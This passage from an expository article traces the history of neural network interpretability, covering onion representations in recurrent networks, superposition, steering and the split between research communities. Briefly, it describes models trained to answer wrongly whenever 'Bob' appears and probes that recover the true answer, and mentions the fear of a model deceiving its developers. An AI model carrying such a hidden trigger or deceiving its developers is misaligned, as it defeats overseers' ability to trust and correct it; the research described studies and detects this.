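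The angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can replace γ(y) by A(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ by A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀. Their product becomes λ · γ(y) − λ · γ₀. The second term is the same for every word, so the softmax cancels it and no probability changes. But A can stretch the space and change the cosine between any two directions. Park, Choe and Veitch chose an A that puts unrelated concepts at right angles, and in those coordinates the input and output directions for a concept coincide. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

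Versions also differ in scope, from the weak claim that networks represent some concepts linearly to the strong claim that they represent all concepts this way. Claude represents character count along a curve, which fits poorly with the idea that every concept is a single direction, although the curve lies within a small linear subspace.

### Order stored as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a clearer exception in gated recurrent units. The networks received up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and had to repeat them in order. While repeating, they received each of their outputs as the next input.

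The researchers also built a toy model of the scheme. It adds the first symbol's vector to its memory at full size, the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.16. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), the sequence B A B becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.16)

To repeat the sequence, the model outputs the symbol with the largest value and subtracts it at the matching size:

| Memory | Output | Subtract |
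|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1.16) | B | 1 × B |
| (0.4, 0.16) | A | 0.4 × A |
| (0, 0.16) | B | 0.16 × B |

This works because each symbol outweighs all later ones together. With a factor of 0.4, the later symbols add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or two thirds, of that symbol's size. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the model has to remove each layer to reach the next.

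No direction in this memory represents the third symbol. The eight possible sequences, ordered by their first memory value, are these:

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Third symbol | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |

The second value is always 1.56 minus the first, so all eight points lie on one line. A linear probe can divide a line only once, but the third symbol changes at every step.

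To find out whether trained networks used this scheme, Csordás and colleagues edited the symbols stored in the hidden state and checked whether the network then repeated the intended sequence. They compared edits that assume a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, or the same vectors at different sizes:

| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Different sizes |
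|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the third kind of edit worked in the two smallest networks. All three worked in the largest ones, so a successful edit doesn't show that the description behind it is the only correct one. The gates help to distinguish the cases. The 64-unit network gradually closed all its gates as the sequence went on, while the 1,024-unit network sharply closed different gates at different positions. Storing order by size suits a small network because 30 symbols then need only 30 distinguishable directions, whereas a separate direction for each symbol in each of nine positions would require 270.

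The result also shows that the usual probes can make a network seem to have forgotten sequences it still remembers. The 64-unit network repeated 97% of sequences without error, but a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from it only 1% of the time, and a small neural network probe only 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 97%.

This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis for small networks on an artificial task. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something similar could occur in large transformers, which also must fit many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they did not test any. The scheme also has limited uses because it gives access to the symbols only in a fixed order.

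### Transformer methods on recurrent networks

Recurrent language models returned in 2023 with Mamba and RWKV, which matched transformers of equal size on standard measures. They are faster to train than LSTMs because of a simpler update. In a simplified form it is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t

where a_t and b_t do not depend on the previous state. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form, with a_{t+1}a_t in place of a_t and a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1} in place of b_t. A computer can therefore combine many steps in parallel. An LSTM does not allow this, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state.

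In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods developed for transformers on these models. The first, steering, takes the average difference between the model's vectors for examples with and without some behaviour, then adds it to the model's vectors. In Mamba, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text. It had little effect on some behaviours, such as flattery, in either model. Steering the recurrent state also worked, but combining the two methods increased the effect only slightly.

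The second method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's vectors. The predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

For the third test, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could still find the right answer to hard questions with "Bob". Averaged over eleven tasks, the AUC for a logistic probe was 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer (guessing gives 0.5). Probes tended to do well on questions about capital cities, general science or the sentiment of a text, but did no better than guessing on some arithmetic tasks.

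*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) is an attempt to trace a mechanism from component to component for one task, which Paulo and colleagues did not try to do. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the transfer of methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

### Text and architecture

What a network keeps track of seems to depend mainly on its training text. The best evidence is a comparison among transformers by the company T-Tech. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how often open models predicted the line breaks. They also trained linear probes to predict the position in the line:

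| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 12–20% | 0.36 (one size) |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the breaks, less than a third as many as Pythia-410M, a smaller model. Since both are transformers and the smaller one did better, architecture and size cannot explain the gap. T-Tech attributes it to how much formatted text the models were trained on, but the two families differ in other ways, so training the same model with and without fixed-width text would be a better test. Probes did about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicted far more of the breaks, so a probe's accuracy is again a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

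The text can also shape how a network stores something. Karkada and colleagues derived curves for months and years from word co-occurrence and found them in both word vectors and a transformer. Like the curve for Claude's character counts, these curves contain waves of different frequencies, and each higher-frequency wave lets a linear probe identify a year more precisely. But word co-occurrence cannot directly explain Claude's curve, because character counts are not words. Gurnee and colleagues obtained a similar shape just by fitting many ordered points into a few dimensions, so similar curves need not have the same origin.

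Architecture matters more for whether a single unit stores a property. Single units stored sentiment and number in LSTMs, whose gates protect individual values, while the transformer studies found directions or groups of units. But architecture alone does not determine how a network stores information. When Csordás and colleagues trained their 64-unit networks without feeding the outputs back in, a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences, compared with 1% when the outputs were fed back. These networks had the same design, size and task as the ones that stored order by magnitude, but they could not remove one symbol at a time without their own outputs as input.

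## Did later interpretability research build on this work or rediscover it?

Many of the researchers who found sentiment, grammatical number and line position inside transformers came from different fields than the researchers who had found them in LSTMs. Their citations show that they took the idea of meaningful directions and units partly from the earlier work on text, but there is no sign that they took circuit analysis from the 1990s work on automaton extraction.

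### Three research communities

The psychologists and computer scientists who studied recurrent networks around 1990 wanted to know what these networks could represent. Elman was responding to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and a network with 70 hidden units was large enough for that purpose.

A second community formed among computational linguists. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe, two of its members, trace its first focused studies of neural networks to about 2016, when Linzen and colleagues published their test of verb agreement. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. Zhang and Bowman presented their untrained baselines at the workshop. In 2020 the ACL gave this research its own track at the main conference.

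The third community started with image recognition. In March 2020, researchers at OpenAI began a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The first, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), claimed that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence came from a network that classifies photographs, in which the researchers found units that detect curves and dog heads.

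Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the approach was new in image research, but when the group turned to language models in 2021, it was continuing work that computational linguists were already doing.

Computational linguists and mechanistic interpretability researchers had little contact at first. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability had no background in language research, and often joined because they believed language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some argued against publishing, in case the results helped others build dangerous systems. Many computational linguists did not know the newer community was growing.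 Machine learning researchers had also long paid more attention to images than to text. Saphra found that at a leading machine learning conference in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Whether the early work counts depends on which one a reader has in mind:

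| Meaning | Early work it covers |
|---|---|
| Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Giulianelli and colleagues, who changed an LSTM's states and thereby its choice of verb, and Lakretz and colleagues, who ablated units, but not Elman, who only observed states |
| Any research on a network's internals | all of it |
| Research by the community that grew out of the Distill articles | none of it |
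| All interpretability research | all of it |

Some researchers want a stricter version of the first meaning, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most of the newer community's early work would not meet that standard either, including its best-known finding, induction heads. These are attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", some heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to what followed it, so the model predicts "B". This explanation doesn't cover how the model detects the repetition or how it turns the result into a prediction.

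Barez and colleagues include Hinton, Elman, Giles, Omlin and Karpathy in the history of mechanistic interpretability, although most of them worked long before the term existed. Their history goes back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain simple networks could represent. Saphra co-wrote the survey, so it is not an independent check on her earlier account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give a much shorter history. They looked mainly for work from 2018 onwards, and their account moves from saliency maps and similar methods to probes and then transformers, leaving out Elman and word vectors.

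If a history written decades later includes an early study, that shows only that the study resembles later work. Citations from the time are better evidence of what researchers had read.

### Directions and single units

*Zoom In* cites 44 works, four of which deal with word vectors or recurrent language models: a word2vec paper, the study by Karpathy and colleagues, the sentiment paper, and its re-examination by Donnelly and Roegiest. Olah and colleagues cite the first three as evidence that networks contain meaningful features, and the fourth for its warning that people may misunderstand units that seem interpretable. So they knew both the famous sentiment result and the main criticism of it. They do not cite Elman, any of the linguists' probing studies, or the paper by Lakretz and colleagues on two number units, published a year earlier.

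*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, including Olah, more clearly borrows directly from work on word vectors. It lists word-vector arithmetic first among the results that led the researchers to think of features as directions, and also mentions interpretable units in recurrent networks. The paper gives the arithmetic as an exact equation, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equal to "queen", and adds only a "but see" reference to another work. Linzen had pointed out in 2016 that the word nearest to the result is often "king" itself, so the borrowed claim was stronger than the evidence for it.

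Elhage and colleagues also proposed a reason why researchers look for directions in word vectors but for single units in other networks. A word vector's coordinates can be changed without affecting the network's outputs, so no single position in the vector is special. A function that acts on each unit separately, such as ReLU, removes this freedom to change coordinates. The same reasoning fits Radford's suggestion that the LSTM's gates led sentiment to be represented in one unit.

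In the study of single units, image and text researchers drew on each other's work. Barez and colleagues describe *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, by Karpathy and colleagues, as an extension of Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's 2014 study of image networks, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Five years after the Karpathy paper, Olah's group of image researchers cited it.

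### Sparse dictionaries

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then try to recover it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second:

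| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are present in only 1% of cases, so saving space this way causes few errors. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

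Arora and colleagues had already described 300-dimensional word vectors as sums of a few items from a dictionary of about 2,000. If those items are real features, this is superposition as defined by Elhage and colleagues, who say it can also occur in word vectors. The new experiment still added something, because training determined how many features the small networks stored, whereas Arora and colleagues chose the size of their dictionary.

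Two versions of the 2022 paper treat this history differently. In one, Elhage and colleagues write that earlier papers had speculated about superposition, and cite two of them. The web version adds that assuming something like superposition had in some cases already helped researchers find interpretable structure. Elhage and colleagues most likely added this acknowledgement when revising the web page. A reader's summary, *Notes from the original paper*, lists the word-sense paper by Arora and colleagues first among earlier work on the idea.

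Sparse autoencoders and the work on word vectors both draw on older research on sparse coding. Arora and colleagues had used ideas from this research. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to decades of it, naming studies from 1996 to 2011, none of them on word vectors. But *SPINE* had applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors in 2017, six years before the method became popular for transformers. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as one of several examples of computational linguists' long interest in sparse codes. Some later researchers on superposition also acknowledge the work on word vectors. For instance, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites both the toy-model paper and the 2015 paper by Faruqui and colleagues.

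### Steering

Analogy arithmetic and steering have nearly the same form:

king + (woman − man)

h + α (h₊ − h₋)

In the second line, h is a hidden state, h₊ and h₋ are average states with and without some behaviour, and α sets the strength. Saphra and Wiegreffe think word-vector analogies clearly influenced the steering methods of 2022 and 2023. But they do not trace this influence through citations, and Elhage and colleagues mention similar arithmetic in networks that generate images, so researchers could also have found the idea there. Researchers probably did borrow from word vectors, but this is harder to document for steering than for directions.

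Controlling a running language model also had a precedent. In 2017, OpenAI described the sentiment unit as "a direct dial to control the sentiment" of generated text. That method fixes the value of one unit, while steering shifts many units at once and keeps the rest of the state's variation.

### Circuits and automata

Circuit analysis seems to have developed independently of the earlier work on extracting automata. Olah and colleagues cite none of that work and say they modeled their approach on cell biology and neuroscience. Barez and colleagues say that recent circuit studies "resonate with" automata extraction, but they do not claim that one led to the other.

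The two methods also differ in that an extracted automaton lists a network's states and transitions but not how the weights produce them, while a circuit describes the weights themselves. However, one test in *Zoom In* resembles Omlin and Giles's method of building a chosen automaton into a network's weights. Olah and colleagues set weights by hand to rebuild the curve detectors and compared the result with the originals. They did this to test an explanation of an existing network, whereas Omlin and Giles wanted to build a network that would behave as planned.

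Lakretz and colleagues provided a closer precursor when they used an LSTM's weights to trace a connection from a unit that tracks sentence structure to the units that track grammatical number. This has the main elements of a small circuit, but they did not test the connection causally.

Computational linguists never stopped studying automata. Saphra and Wiegreffe name automata theory as one of the interests that still distinguish these linguists from the newer interpretability community, where it is a small but growing subject.

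### From the sentiment neuron to GPT

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both the 2017 sentiment paper and the 2018 GPT paper. In OpenAI's post about the sentiment unit, they concluded that training large models on large amounts of data, only to predict the next step, may be a good way to learn representations that help with other tasks. GPT put this idea into practice the following year.

The post also reported that the LSTM struggled with text unlike the product reviews it was trained on. It did less well on long documents too, probably because it had trouble remembering anything over hundreds or thousands of characters. The researchers proposed training on more varied text and using models that work at several timescales. For GPT they instead adopted the transformer, whose attention mechanism made it easier to use information from much earlier in the text.

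GPT continued the same research, since the people and plans overlapped. It is less clear how much the discovery of the unit mattered. OpenAI's case for larger models rested mainly on classification with few labels, and those scores came from all 4,096 units. But the researchers were "very surprised" to find an interpretable unit and believed that other large predictive networks would have such features too, which may have added to their confidence. ELMo, developed at about the same time, also used language models to help with other tasks, so the sentiment paper was not the only source of that idea.

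### The complaint about reinvention

When the newer community began to publish at academic conferences, computational linguists complained on social media that it ignored their work. Jacob Andreas wrote in 2023 that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper on reading and controlling language models failed to engage with about five years of research. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that published work had already covered much of another text, except for its use of an autoencoder, which he suspected was mostly unnecessary.

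These remarks are brief, and some come from people whose own research was at issue. Activation patching is a more solid example. In a popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point to two groups that had already used it on neural networks in 2020. They add that popular guides often cover the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward.

The strongest argument in defense of the newer work is its scale. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, whereas Lakretz and colleagues had examined 1,300 units. Causal tests also became more common. Few early methods for studying units were causal by design, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, though researchers had tested LSTMs by intervention since at least 2017. Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders find features without labels,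 but Elman's clustering and the dictionaries of Arora and colleagues did not need labels either.

The newer community also made discoveries with no clear precedent. The work on induction heads explained how attention heads work together, whereas earlier researchers had described what single heads do. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this work excited computational linguists too.

Their stronger complaint is that the newer community has repeated old arguments as well as old results. Critics of sparse autoencoders now ask for interventions to show that a model uses the features the autoencoders find, as critics of probes did from 2018 onwards. The ACL was partly responsible for the separation, because its former restrictions on preprints (papers released before peer review) discouraged the newer group from submitting work there. Since then, many computational linguists have begun to call their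 own research mechanistic.

### From theories of mind to safety

Later researchers also had different aims. Elman wanted to know how a mind might process language, while Linzen and colleagues wanted to know how much grammar a network can learn from text. Olah and colleagues proposed studying networks as biologists study organisms, and judging an explanation by whether it predicts the effects of editing the weights.

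Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They fear that behavioural tests alone will miss serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. Elman could answer Fodor and Pylyshyn with one network able to represent nested clauses, but a developer who relies on a model needs a different kind of evidence. An account of a few of the model's features is not enough, because the developer has to know what that particular model will do, including in situations nobody has tested.

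Barez and colleagues leave open whether current methods can meet this demand, and some safety researchers doubt the work is worth pursuing. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if that view prevails, some of the people and money will leave the field, while other researchers will continue out of scientific curiosity.
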